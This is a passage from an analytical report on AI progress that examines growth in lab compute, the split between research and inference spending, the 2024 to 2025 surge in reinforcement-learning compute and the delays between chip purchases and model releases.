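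The nearly identical growth in both years suggests a steady pace, but the method may exaggerate the steadiness because the electricity figures are projections published in 2024, not meter readings. As a check, Korinek and McKelvey also estimated worldwide spending from chip sales, and found that growth slowed sharply, from 291 percent in 2024 to 166 percent in 2025. They consider the two methods consistent after allowing for the difference in geography, but neither series shows growth speeding up between 2024 and 2025. Both series start in 2023, so they can't be compared with the years before the boom.

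Korinek and McKelvey also publish a "quality-adjusted" measure of training, which grew by about 780 percent a year. They calculated it by combining the growth in compute with an earlier estimate that software efficiency improves threefold each year. Because the calculation assumes a steady rate of software progress, it can't show whether research began to pay off better. They also could not separate compute used for research from compute used to run chatbots, because they had almost no data on how companies divide their compute and assumed an even split in every year.

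### Compute at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI is the only leading laboratory that has published its computing capacity over several years. It reported about 0.2 gigawatts of data-centre power at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures into 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Electrical power tripled each year, while computing capacity grew about fourfold because newer chips do more with the same electricity.

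Growth seems to have risen from 3.7-fold in 2024 to 4.5-fold in 2025, but the difference is within the margin of error. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes a second estimate that starts from OpenAI's reported cloud bills. This estimate gives a similar figure for the end of 2025 but 506,000 H100-equivalents for the end of 2024, which implies growth of only about 3.2-fold in 2025.

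OpenAI's computing bills were $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend about $50 billion in 2026. Spending would then roughly triple in 2026, after growing 2.4-fold in 2025. Higher rents would absorb some of the increase, but Epoch AI expects newer chips to keep computing power growing about fourfold a year.

Figures for Anthropic are less direct. Journalists reported that it spent $2.5 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that its computing power grew faster, from about 209,000 to 1.19 million H100-equivalents, but the 2024 estimate is based on spending and the 2025 estimate on data-centre power. The 2025 power figure comes from a memo that OpenAI, a rival, sent to investors. According to the memo, Anthropic's data centres had about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity,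 yet its compute bill was only 42 percent as large. Anthropic may have added most of its chips late in the year, or paid less for them, since it uses many custom chips from Amazon and Google. The press reported that its spending was set to double from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second, almost as much in three months as in all of 2025.

OpenAI's compute, and probably Anthropic's, has grown faster than the world's stock of AI chips, which tripled in 2025. This was possible because their share was small, together perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the chips in operation at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if their share is 20 percent and their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, the share will double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent within five. After that, their compute could grow no faster than chip production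 allows.

None of these series starts before the end of 2023, so they can't show whether growth at the labs sped up. Earlier training runs give indirect evidence. The largest run grew about 4.5-fold a year between GPT-3 and GPT-4. If final training runs used a constant share of OpenAI's compute in those years, its total compute grew at about the same rate, and the fourfold growth since 2023 is not an acceleration. If they used a rising share, its total compute grew more slowly, and growth has since sped up. No public data show which happened.

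### How the laboratories divide their compute

Laboratories use compute for very different activities, and only some of them improve future models. Epoch AI broke down OpenAI's 2024 compute spending using figures the company had shown to investors. OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on inference, the computing that answers users' requests, and about $5 billion on research and development. The $5 billion includes $3 billion for training and $2 billion for research compute. OpenAI had listed research compute as $1 billion spread over "multiple years", and Epoch AI doubled it because it took this to mean two years. The investor documents date from September 2024, so their figures for the last quarter are forecasts.

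Epoch AI then estimated how much of the $5 billion went into the final runs that produced released models. For GPT-4.5, it multiplied the number of chips by the length of the run and the price per chip-hour. Plausible values are 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, which gives a cost between about $130 million and almost $1.2 billion. For the other models, Epoch AI estimated the FLOP first and converted them into dollars. All the final runs together cost roughly $500 million, or about a tenth of the $5 billion, as mentioned earlier. The rest paid for experiments, basic research, synthetic data and unreleased models.

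Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, repeated the calculation for two Chinese companies that had disclosed their research spending when they went public. Final runs took 12.3 percent of R&D compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent without its video models, but this is a lower bound because Denain and Wu could not also exclude the research spending on those models. Final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

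These figures cover a single period at each of three companies, so they show no trend. For OpenAI, however, 2024 and 2025 can be compared. Inference took about a quarter of its compute spending in 2024 and, according to Epoch AI, roughly half of its compute in 2025. Half of the $16.3 billion OpenAI spent on compute in 2025 is about $8 billion, so its compute spending on research and development grew only about 1.6-fold, while its inference spending more than quadrupled. Computing power for research and development grew faster than spending on it because newer chips provide more computing power per dollar. If the same split applies to OpenAI's computing power, the part used for research and development grew two- to threefold in 2025, while the total grew three- to fourfold or more.

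Serving a billion users absorbed much of the growth in OpenAI's compute. Its research compute therefore grew more slowly than its spending, and probably more slowly than the compute used in the largest training runs did in earlier years. It is unclear how fast research compute grew in 2023 and 2024, the years that matter most for the change in capability, because no comparable breakdown of compute exists for 2023. The pattern may also have been different at Anthropic, which spent most of its compute budget on research and training in 2025.

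### Research staff

Research staff is the input with the worst data, because there is no public yearly count of researchers, before or after 2022. Outsiders see total headcount at best, and that becomes a poorer guide once a company starts to sell products. A March 2026 study of leading AI companies' job postings, listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, found a fast increase in sales and marketing roles, so total headcount could grow quickly while research teams grew at their old pace.

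Spending on salaries is not a reliable measure of how many researchers the field has. In 2025, Meta offered top researchers enormous pay packages to join its new laboratory. When a researcher changes companies for higher pay, spending on research rises but the number of researchers in the field stays the same. Staff growth at a single company can also overstate growth in the field, because some of the new hires come from competitors.

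AI labour also makes the count harder. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had recently doubled about every month. Agent use was negligible in 2022, so its growth has certainly sped up, but a dollar of agent use does not buy a fixed amount of research. It is not known whether the number of human researchers has grown faster or slower since 2022.

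## How much did reinforcement learning compute add?

In late 2024, developers began using a fast-growing share of their training compute for reinforcement learning, which had used very little until then. Figures for total training compute don't show this shift, because the total could keep growing at its old pace while reinforcement learning compute grew many times faster. If a FLOP of reinforcement learning also added more capability than a FLOP of pretraining, the shift could explain a faster rise in scores that growth in total compute cannot.

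### How the training works

Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks needs problems whose answers a program can check, such as a math question with a known result or a coding task with automatic tests. Developers start from a pretrained model, usually train it on worked solutions, and then run a training loop thousands of times. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), a study carried out mostly at Meta, describes a typical version of this loop.

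The model writes 16 answers to each of 48 problems, with up to about 12,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning before each solution. A program marks each answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong, then subtracts the average mark of the 16 answers to that problem. If four of the 16 are right, the average is 0.25, so each right answer gets 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. The training algorithm adjusts the model to make answers with positive marks more likely and those with negative marks less likely. The updated model then answers the next batch of problems.

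The model learns nothing from a problem that it always or never solves, because all 16 answers then end up with zero. Khatri and colleagues left such problems out of the calculation and permanently removed any that the model solved at least 90 percent of the time. A developer that wants to scale up therefore needs new problems of suitable difficulty as well as more chips.

Until about September 2024, most developers used a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). They used post-training largely to shape a model's behaviour, and had no reliable way to make a model much more capable by spending much more compute on it. With the techniques behind reasoning models, tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, and took a hundredth as much additional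 compute.

Outsiders had little reason to track reinforcement learning compute when it made up one percent of the total. Once it mattered, companies kept the numbers private. When OpenAI announced o1, it published a chart of scores rising with reinforcement learning compute, but left the numbers off the compute axis.

### What developers have disclosed

OpenAI gave its clearest figure in a livestream about o3, the successor to o1. A chart plotted scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, against the compute used to train versions of both models. The final o3 used ten times as much as o1, and OpenAI released it only four months after o1. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* says the axis almost certainly shows reinforcement learning compute alone. The earliest version of o1 on the chart used a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored about 25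 percent, which would be very unlikely if that were all the compute used to train it.

The chart gives a ratio but no amount. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that scored about as well as o1, Epoch AI puts reinforcement learning at about 20 percent of pretraining compute, while Khatri and colleagues give 3.75 percent for its sibling R1-Zero. Epoch AI's estimates for other models are far lower, at under 1 percent for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and under 0.01 percent for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. But Nvidia and Microsoft first trained these models on reasoning written by other companies' models, so they are weak evidence of what a company needs to set a new record.

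Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that every company still spent little on reinforcement learning, and that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains. He expected budgets to reach hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars.

Elon Musk's company xAI appears to have been the first to scale reinforcement learning compute to the level of pretraining. According to xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), it used its cluster of 200,000 chips for reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale", with more than ten times the compute it had used before. xAI also claimed that better infrastructure and algorithms made its training six times as compute-efficient. R&D World, a trade magazine, reported that xAI's co-founder Jimmy Ba claimed ten times the reinforcement learning compute of any rival model. These are claims from a product launch, and xAI's announcement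 contains no FLOP figures. Reinforcement learning and pretraining can also take equal chip time without using equal FLOP, because chips do less arithmetic per hour while a model generates text, as it does in reinforcement learning.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Until GPT-5, each generation of OpenAI's GPT models used roughly a hundred times the training compute of the one before. Another such step would have taken about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Instead, GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier.

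Epoch AI explains the decision with illustrative costs. Pretraining a model like GPT-4.5 might cost $200 million and its post-training $2 million. With the new techniques, the same $2 million of post-training could give equal performance after only $20 million of pretraining. The saving is a rough estimate and varies between benchmarks, but if it is even roughly that large, OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with a smaller model.

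OpenAI could also have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the compute for experiments and the problems to train on. OpenAI was under competitive pressure to release something soon, particularly since Anthropic's models were better at coding. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's much smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, and saw this as a disaster.

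GPT-5 was an extreme case of a wider pattern. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most models that set capability records used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, so their training compute grew at most about 1.6-fold a year. The largest training runs grew fourfold to fivefold a year, partly because of models such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which did not clearly beat smaller rivals. Training compute therefore grew more slowly than usual for the models behind the faster rise in the capability index.

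GPT-5 was not cheap to develop, even though its final training run was smaller. OpenAI's total spending on research and development compute kept growing in 2025, and much of the work on reasoning models went into experiments.

### A surge inside a steady total

Suppose a company starts with 100 units of training compute and quadruples the total every year. In the first year, it also raises reinforcement learning's share of that compute from 1 to 50 percent, then keeps it there.

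| | Start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total training compute | 100 | 400 | 1,600 |
| Reinforcement learning share | 1% | 50% | 50% |
| Reinforcement learning compute | 1 | 200 | 800 |
| Growth of reinforcement learning compute | | ×200 | ×4 |
| Pretraining and other compute | 99 | 200 | 800 |
| Growth of pretraining and other compute | | ×2 | ×4 |

In the first year, reinforcement learning compute grew 200-fold while pretraining compute only doubled. The top row shows only steady fourfold growth in the total, which alone gives no reason for faster progress.

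The company cannot repeat the first year's 200-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute. Reinforcement learning already takes 50 percent of training compute, so its share can at most double. Even if the company stopped pretraining altogether, reinforcement learning compute could grow only eightfold in the second year. In practice it grows fourfold, at the same rate as total training compute. If each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds the same amount of capability, the first year's increase adds nearly four times as much as the second year's.

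The case for a temporary speed-up is that scores rise faster while companies move compute into a neglected stage of training, then more slowly once the split of compute between stages settles. Epoch AI expected the surge in reinforcement learning compute to end quickly. If that compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would reach the scale of the largest training runs by about 2026, and after that it could only grow as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year. In September 2025 Epoch AI still expected the surge to last not much more than a year.

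### Does capability rise with the logarithm of reinforcement learning compute?

The argument depends on how gains shrink as compute grows, and the published studies do not quite agree on the shape of the curve. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 chip-hours on reinforcement learning experiments, mostly with a small model of 8 billion parameters, and fitted this curve:

reward gain at compute C = (A − R₀) × 1 / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

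Here R₀ is the model's success rate at the start, and A is the ceiling it would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the success rate climbs. When B is 2, about the value Khatri and colleagues found for their best recipe, doubling the compute from C_mid raises the share of the gain achieved from 50 to 80 percent. Doubling it again raises the share to 94 percent, which leaves only 6 percent to gain from further training of the same model on the same problems.

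They then tested the curve's predictions by fitting it to the first 50,000 chip-hours of their longest run and extending it to 100,000. The actual results followed the forecast closely. Some changes to the method, such as the choice of loss function (the formula that turns marks into updates), raised the ceiling, while others only got the model there sooner. A bigger pretrained model had a much higher ceiling and overtook the small one using a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute. Interconnects' newsletter post *How to scale RL* stresses that these curves are very different from the pretraining scaling laws. The curves predict the later part of a run from its early results.

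Large developers instead report that performance rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, with no sign of levelling off. Microsoft AI (2026) describes this pattern over many thousands of training steps of its MAI-Thinking-1 model, and Meta reports it for Muse Spark, including on tasks that were not in the model's training. Both companies were presenting their own products, but independent work suggests why they might see a line. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), the flattening usually appears only late in training, far beyond where most runs stop, so a straight line and an S-curve both fit the observed part almost perfectly. Forecasts from either curve were reliable up to about twice the observed compute in mathematics, and less reliable in coding and planning. Nobody has published a test over the hundredfold or larger increases that matter for the temporary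 speed-up.

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess to study how much of its compute a developer should give to reinforcement learning. They chose chess because experiments take little compute and a program can check every move. They pretrained models of up to 1 billion parameters on human games, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Gains were again roughly linear in the logarithm of compute, and they came faster for models with more pretraining. In their fitted law, the best share for reinforcement learning rose with the compute budget, from about 20 percent for a 50-million-parameter model to 28 percent for a 680-million-parameter one.

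If something similar holds for large language models, the move from 1 percent to a fifth or more was an improvement, companies that stay at 1 percent are wasting compute, and a share of 50 percent may already be too high. Shen and colleagues found the same link between pretraining and later gains in a 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, but they did not look for the best share in that model. Their models are also thousands of times smaller than the leading ones, so the percentages may not carry over.

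### Ord's argument

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, thinks the surge in reinforcement learning compute improved models surprisingly little. His October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?* compares the two halves of OpenAI's original o1 chart, which show AIME scores rising with reinforcement learning compute and with inference compute, the amount of thinking the model does before it answers. Over about a hundredfold increase in each, reinforcement learning raised the score from about 33 to 66 percent, while inference raised it from roughly 20 to 80 percent. At that rate, reinforcement learning would need a 10,000-fold increase to match the gain from a hundredfold increase in inference.

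The o3 chart fits this rate, with the score rising from about 26 to 88 percent over a 10,000-fold increase. Ord also found that o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3, and o3 about three times as many to match GPT-5. He would expect this if each model had ten times the reinforcement learning compute of the last, but OpenAI has confirmed the tenfold increase only for o3.

Other researchers estimate that a thousandfold increase in inference gives about the same gain as a hundredfold increase in pretraining, which is roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next. Ord reasons that since reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold steps as inference, it would take a millionfold increase to give the same gain. He attributes this to how little the model learns from each answer. In pretraining it gets a correction for every token, while in reinforcement learning it may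 write thousands of tokens and get a single mark for right or wrong. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, a 2025 essay published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that reinforcement learning provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pretraining.

Companies accepted these returns because reinforcement learning started from so little compute. If it takes 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute. Once the two stages use equal compute, another tenfold increase raises the total 5.5-fold, from 2 to 11 times the pretraining compute. Ord estimated that companies had already scaled up reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase on a run the size of Grok 4's would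 take as much electricity as the world uses in five years. He expected room for perhaps one more tenfold increase after GPT-5, after which gains would no longer be cheap.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but doubts the 10,000-fold figure. Ord read the slopes off a few points on a chart without numbers, and better methods can change them. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the best recipe had a slope more than twice as steep as a common older one. OpenAI also had little reason to use reinforcement learning compute efficiently while it was such a small part of the total cost. And reinforcement learning lets models do some tasks that they could not have done before with any amount of extra thinking, which a comparison on AIME cannot show.

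### Testing the temporary speed-up

We can use Ord's rates to test whether reinforcement learning could have produced the faster rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index. He estimates that a 1,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute improves models as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. If each 2.7-fold increase in pretraining compute (one unit of natural log) adds 4 to 6.5 index points, as earlier estimates suggest, the example's 200-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute would add 7 to 11 points in a year. The fourfold growth afterwards would add only 2 to 3.

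Since September 2024, reasoning models have gained 14 points a year on the index, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models, a difference of 8 points. A surge in reinforcement learning compute of this size would be about enough to explain the difference, even at Ord's poor conversion rate. This makes a temporary speed-up plausible, but the calculation multiplies several rough conversion rates and assumes that everything else kept adding its usual 6 points a year. That assumption is doubtful because the record-setting models used little more training compute than GPT-4.

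By the same figures, the index should slow to about 8 or 9 points a year once the surge ends. If that slowdown had begun in January 2026, the June record would have been about 2 points below the reasoning trend line. It was half a point above the line, and the index data of 1 September 2026 show no slowdown. This is fairly weak evidence against an early end to the surge, because 2 points is a small gap and the line was fitted to the same models. A slowdown that began in the summer would not be visible yet.

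The surge may have lasted longer than expected. Ord believed in October 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached equal shares, so they still had some room to raise reinforcement learning's share. Better recipes, like the sixfold efficiency gain that xAI claimed, have the same effect as more compute and can continue after the share stops rising. Companies may also have gone back to larger pretrained models, which would make each step of reinforcement learning more productive, judging by the chess experiments. If any of these kept the index on its trend, the speed-up depended on more than a one-off shift of compute.

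### The case for counting it as software progress

So far we have treated reinforcement learning compute as an input that grew very quickly. If we count only total training compute, the same events look like the discovery of a more efficient training recipe. In Epoch AI's example, the old recipe cost $202 million and the new one gets the same performance for $22 million. By the usual definition, software efficiency has risen about ninefold, and the company could benefit without growing its compute any faster.

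Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* fits a curve of benchmark scores against pretraining compute for a family of models, then uses it to estimate how much compute an ordinary model would have needed to match its reasoning counterpart. On a set of difficult science questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o would have needed about nine times its compute to match o1. Across several benchmarks and model pairs, including two versions of Anthropic's Claude, the central estimate was about tenfold, with a range from no gain to a hundredfold. The reasoning models probably used less than 20 percent more training compute than their ordinary counterparts.

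A tenfold gain in efficiency should add 9 to 15 points to the capability index. The jump between Epoch AI's two trend lines in September 2024 was only 4.7 points, which is what two to three times as much compute would add. The tenfold estimate comes from mathematics and science tests, where reasoning helps most, while about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement. The first reasoning models on the trend line were also weaker than the o1 version in the ninefold comparison.

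Both ways of counting leave out the compute a model uses to answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens with extended thinking as without it, and Epoch AI attributes roughly half of the Claude gain to this longer thinking. Ord thinks most of the improvement in the first reasoning models came from longer thinking. So some of the apparent gain per unit of training compute came from using more compute on each answer, and the index includes the higher score but not the extra compute. Epoch AI replies that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls about five- to tenfold a year. The extra cost is therefore temporary for users, but the record scores in the index come from new models when they are most expensive.

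The two ways of counting lead to different forecasts. If growth in reinforcement learning compute caused the speed-up, progress must slow when reinforcement learning's share of total compute stops rising, unless total compute grows faster. If better recipes and training problems caused it, progress depends on whether researchers keep finding more of them. Epoch AI cautioned in April 2026 that the data cannot separate these causes, because heavier reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more inference compute all arrived within a few months of each other.

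### What data would decide it

The most useful figures would be the FLOP that each leading model since 2023 used for pretraining and for reinforcement learning. These figures would show when the surge started, how large it was at each company and whether it has ended. The public record consists only of one ratio from OpenAI, xAI's launch claims and estimates for a few openly documented models.

Companies could also run experiments to separate the effect of compute from that of the training recipe. If a laboratory trained the same pretrained model with its 2024 and 2026 recipes, using equal reinforcement learning compute and equal limits on thinking, any difference in scores would be software progress. Repeating each run with 10 and 100 times the compute would show how much compute alone adds. Khatri and colleagues made such comparisons on small models, but covering a hundredfold range of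 compute on a leading model would cost a large part of a company's research budget.

Without such experiments, the best evidence will come from companies where reinforcement learning's share of compute has already settled. If xAI's reinforcement learning compute really reached the scale of its pretraining compute with Grok 4 in July 2025, it can have grown only a little faster than the company's total compute since then. If xAI's later models improved as quickly as before on the index, with similar token use and without unusually fast growth in total compute, a one-off shift of compute to reinforcement learning cannot be the main explanation.

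## How long does new spending take to show up in models?

A company that raises money has to turn it into working chips, experiments and a training run before it can release a better model. If that takes a year, 2023 spending is what matters for the 2024 speed-up, and comparing scores with budgets from the same year matches the wrong figures.

### From order to release

Most of the typical durations below for chips and buildings come from Epoch AI's 2025 study of lead times and its construction records for large sites. The stages overlap, since a company can order chips while builders are still at work, so the durations do not add up to the total time.

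| Stage | Typical duration | Dated case |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips that a cloud company already runs | Days | Google Cloud accepts reservations six hours to three days ahead |
| Buying chips | About 6 months | 6 months for 10,000 extra chips at Meta |
| Building a data centre for 100,000 chips or more | 1 to 2 years | 122 days for xAI's Colossus |
| Building a site of 1 gigawatt | 1 to 3.6 years | 12 months planned for Colossus 2 |
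| Fitting out a finished building and starting the cluster | About 5 months | 19 days from first rack to training at Colossus |
| Experiments before the final run | No public figure | None |
| Pretraining | 3 to 5.5 months | About 4 months for Grok 3 |
| Post-training, testing and release | 1.5 to 7 months | About 6 weeks for Grok 3, 7 months for GPT-4 |

xAI's Colossus cluster in Memphis has the most complete public record. Fortune (2024) reported that xAI chose the site in June 2024, and that Elon Musk announced on 2 September that 100,000 H100s were online, 122 days after work began. That would put the start of work in early May, before the reported choice of site, so it is unclear which step xAI counted as the start. According to NVIDIA, training began 19 days after the first rack of chips arrived. Junge, in *Some Grok 3 Launch Highlights*, dates the end of Grok 3's pretraining to early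 January 2025. Musk said Grok 3 used ten times the compute of Grok 2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*. SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI unveils Grok-3 with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2025) reported that xAI launched the model on 17 February.

That makes about nine and a half months from the start of the count to a public model, and five and a half from a working cluster. The full delay may have been longer, since buyers of H100s typically waited tens of weeks for the chips. xAI was unusually quick. According to its *Our gigafactory of compute*, others had told the company that building the cluster would take 24 months. At that pace, the same model would have come out in autumn 2026.

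GPT-4 spent longer in the last stage. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) dates the end of training to August 2022, seven months before the release in March 2023. OpenAI ran the report's exams on versions of the model from 16 December, 23 February and 1 March, so it was still changing the model within weeks of the release. But its tests suggested that training on human feedback had not significantly changed what the model could do. OpenAI therefore probably had much of the capability that the index records for March 2023 by August 2022.

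No model from 2026 has a public record of every stage. The closest case is the Colossus 2 data center, which according to Epoch AI went from no working chips in early September 2025 to 280,000 H100-equivalents by mid-October and 560,000 by April 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) projected that the site would pass 1 gigawatt in February 2026. In April it had only about half the capacity that Epoch AI expected for July, so the schedule probably slipped. These records don't cover the training runs at the site.

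Alderson, in *Are we dismissing AI spend before the 6x lands?*, estimates that the whole delay from chip to model is about 12 months, including at least six from installation to the end of training. This is only a blogger's estimate, but it falls between the time Colossus took and the time an ordinary building project takes. The delay may also be growing, since Epoch AI found that training times for leading language models have grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Epoch AI expects training times to stop growing at about nine months, because longer runs would make little economic sense.

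### Matching scores to earlier spending

A lag matters mainly when the growth rate of inputs changes, because at a constant rate last year's growth is the same as this year's. Suppose a company's training compute grows 2.5-fold in most years but sixfold in 2023, its software efficiency triples every year, and new compute takes a year to affect its models. Under the earlier rule of 6.5 index points per unit of natural log, its index rises by about 13 points in 2023 and 19 in 2024.

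An analyst who ignores the lag divides the 2023 gain by the sixfold growth and the 2024 gain by the 2.5-fold growth. Software efficiency then seems to have risen only 1.25-fold in 2023 and 7.2-fold in 2024, as if research had nearly stalled and then made a breakthrough, although software improved at the same rate in both years.

The same procedure works on the real series. The date when scores began to rise faster ranges from April 2024 on the ECI to October 2024 on METR's time horizon. The table shows how fast spending was growing at three points before then.

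| Assumed lag | Date of the spending | Capital spending of cloud companies, yearly | Computing power of AI chips sold, yearly | Could this spending have caused the speed-up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | April to October 2024 | ×1.6 | ×2.5 | Only through chips that were already running |
| 12 months | April to October 2023 | ×1.0 | ×6 | Chip purchases could, total capital spending could not |
| 24 months | April to October 2022 | ×1.2 | No estimate | Capital spending could not, chip purchases unknown |

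Total capital spending does not fit at any of the three lags. It did not surge until 2024, and most of it came too late even for that autumn's models. Purchases of AI chips in 2023 fit much better. A chip sold in spring 2023 could have been running by autumn and helped produce a model by mid-2024.

This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the lag can be chosen to fit and the date of the bend is uncertain by more than a year, so some series will match by chance. Later data provide a better check. Growth in chip sales fell from sixfold to 2.5-fold in 2024. With a one-year lag, progress should have slowed in 2025, but the index kept rising at 14 points a year until June 2026.

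The stock of installed chips was still tripling in 2025, which may explain why there was no slowdown. If the stock had only doubled each year before the boom, and training compute had grown at the same rate as the stock, the shift from doubling to tripling would add about 2.6 points a year, roughly a third of the speed-up on the index. But the compute used in the largest training runs did not grow faster, so the extra chips must have contributed mainly through experiments.

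### Shortcuts and detours

A company that rents compute skips the slowest stages. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, and journalists reported $2.5 billion for 2024. That is almost a sixfold rise if both figures include the same costs. Some of the 2024 money could have reached models the same year, so the first row of the table does not rule out every effect. Annual totals don't show how much of that money Anthropic spent before the spring.

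Renting chips shortens the wait only if someone else has already bought them. Epoch AI notes that ordinary cloud customers can reserve hundreds or a few thousand chips, and that 1,000 H100s running for two months provide about 10^24 FLOP, a twentieth of GPT-4's training compute. Larger deals have to be negotiated. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 chips in a Microsoft cluster, while xAI tried to work with Oracle's cloud for Grok 3 and then decided to buy its own chips. An existing cluster can also get a new user. Epoch AI now lists Anthropic, a rival of xAI, as the user of Colossus 1, so Anthropic can train on chips that xAI installed in 2024 without waiting for a new building.

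Research compute affects released models less directly, because experiments have to improve a training method before a released model can use it. The delay depends on which stage of training the method changes. A better pretraining recipe can't be used until the next large run, but a better post-training recipe can be applied to an existing model right away. OpenAI went from o1 to o3 in only four months.

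The effects of new chips are therefore spread over perhaps half a year to two years or more, so a sudden rise in spending should speed up score gains gradually. The 4.7-point jump of September 2024 looks more like the result of a discovery, although extra chips may have helped researchers make it sooner.

### Models that exist before the public sees them

Public scores are dated by a model's release, so they lag its completion by however long the company waits to release it. A constant delay shifts the trend later without changing its slope, but a shrinking delay makes progress look faster. If the time between finishing a model and releasing it fell over two years from seven months, as with GPT-4, to six weeks, as with Grok 3, the public would see 29.5 months of progress in 24 months. The trend would look 23 percent steeper even though the pace of progress inside the laboratories had not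 changed.

That would be a sizeable part of a 90 percent speed-up. But the two models come from different companies, and xAI was racing to catch up, so we can't conclude that the delay shrank across the field. It may have grown in 2026. Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview in April. An outside estimate put it at about 161 on the ECI, which Todd considers slightly too high, and the record among public models reached that level only in June. A longer delay makes progress look slower to the public than it is, and the company can use the model for its own research in the meantime.

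### What the spending of 2025 and 2026 will buy

With a lag of one to two years, capital spending from 2025 should affect models from 2026 and 2027, and spending from 2026 should affect those from 2027 and 2028. Alderson argues that the strongest models of late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3, came from the chips installed by 2024, and that the effects of a sixfold larger stock by the end of 2026 are still to come.

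His figures do not imply faster progress, because a sixfold increase in two years is only about 2.4-fold a year. The Morgan Stanley estimates he cites for the output of advanced packaging, an essential step in making AI chips, rise from 117,000 wafers in 2023 to 370,000, 670,000 and 1 million in the next three years. Growth therefore slows from 3.2-fold to 1.8-fold to 1.5-fold. Better chip designs add to this growth, but they would have to improve faster every year to make up for the slowdown. On these numbers, the coming chips can keep scores rising but give little reason to expect a second bend.

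Part of the money will also take longer to show up in models. A gigawatt of servers typically costs $44 billion, according to Epoch AI. About $30 billion of that pays for computing hardware, which companies can buy close to the opening date. The rest pays for things like buildings, cooling and land, and preparing the site takes years. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana was already on Epoch AI's list in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the site's first large block of chips in January 2028.

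Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in investment adds about a year to the lead time. Renting a few chips takes no time, while building a new chip factory takes four to five years. Investors want to see returns from one step before they pay for the next, so longer waits also slow the growth of spending. By this reasoning, a trillion-dollar cluster that the trend implies for around 2030 would be delayed until about 2035. The calculation assumes that OpenAI's compute grows 2.2-fold a year, well below its recent pace, and Epoch AI accepts that lead times might lengthen only half as much. Epoch AI also thought that, despite the slowdown, labs could keep raising training compute fivefold a year for another year or two from 2025 by giving training a larger share of their chips.

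### Could the training pauses of 2026 serve as a test?

If training stopped suddenly and scores stopped rising some months later, the delay between the two could show the lag directly. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks over safety concerns, and Anthropic reported pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI stopped further training and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in new safeguards.

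The August pauses were too short to have a measurable effect. At 14 points a year, two weeks of progress is about half a point on the ECI, while the 90 percent interval for a single model, o1, is almost three points wide in Epoch AI's data. A three-month pause would reduce progress by about 3.5 points, which might be barely detectable, but another company could set the next record and hide the gap. The test would need a series of scores for the paused company alone.

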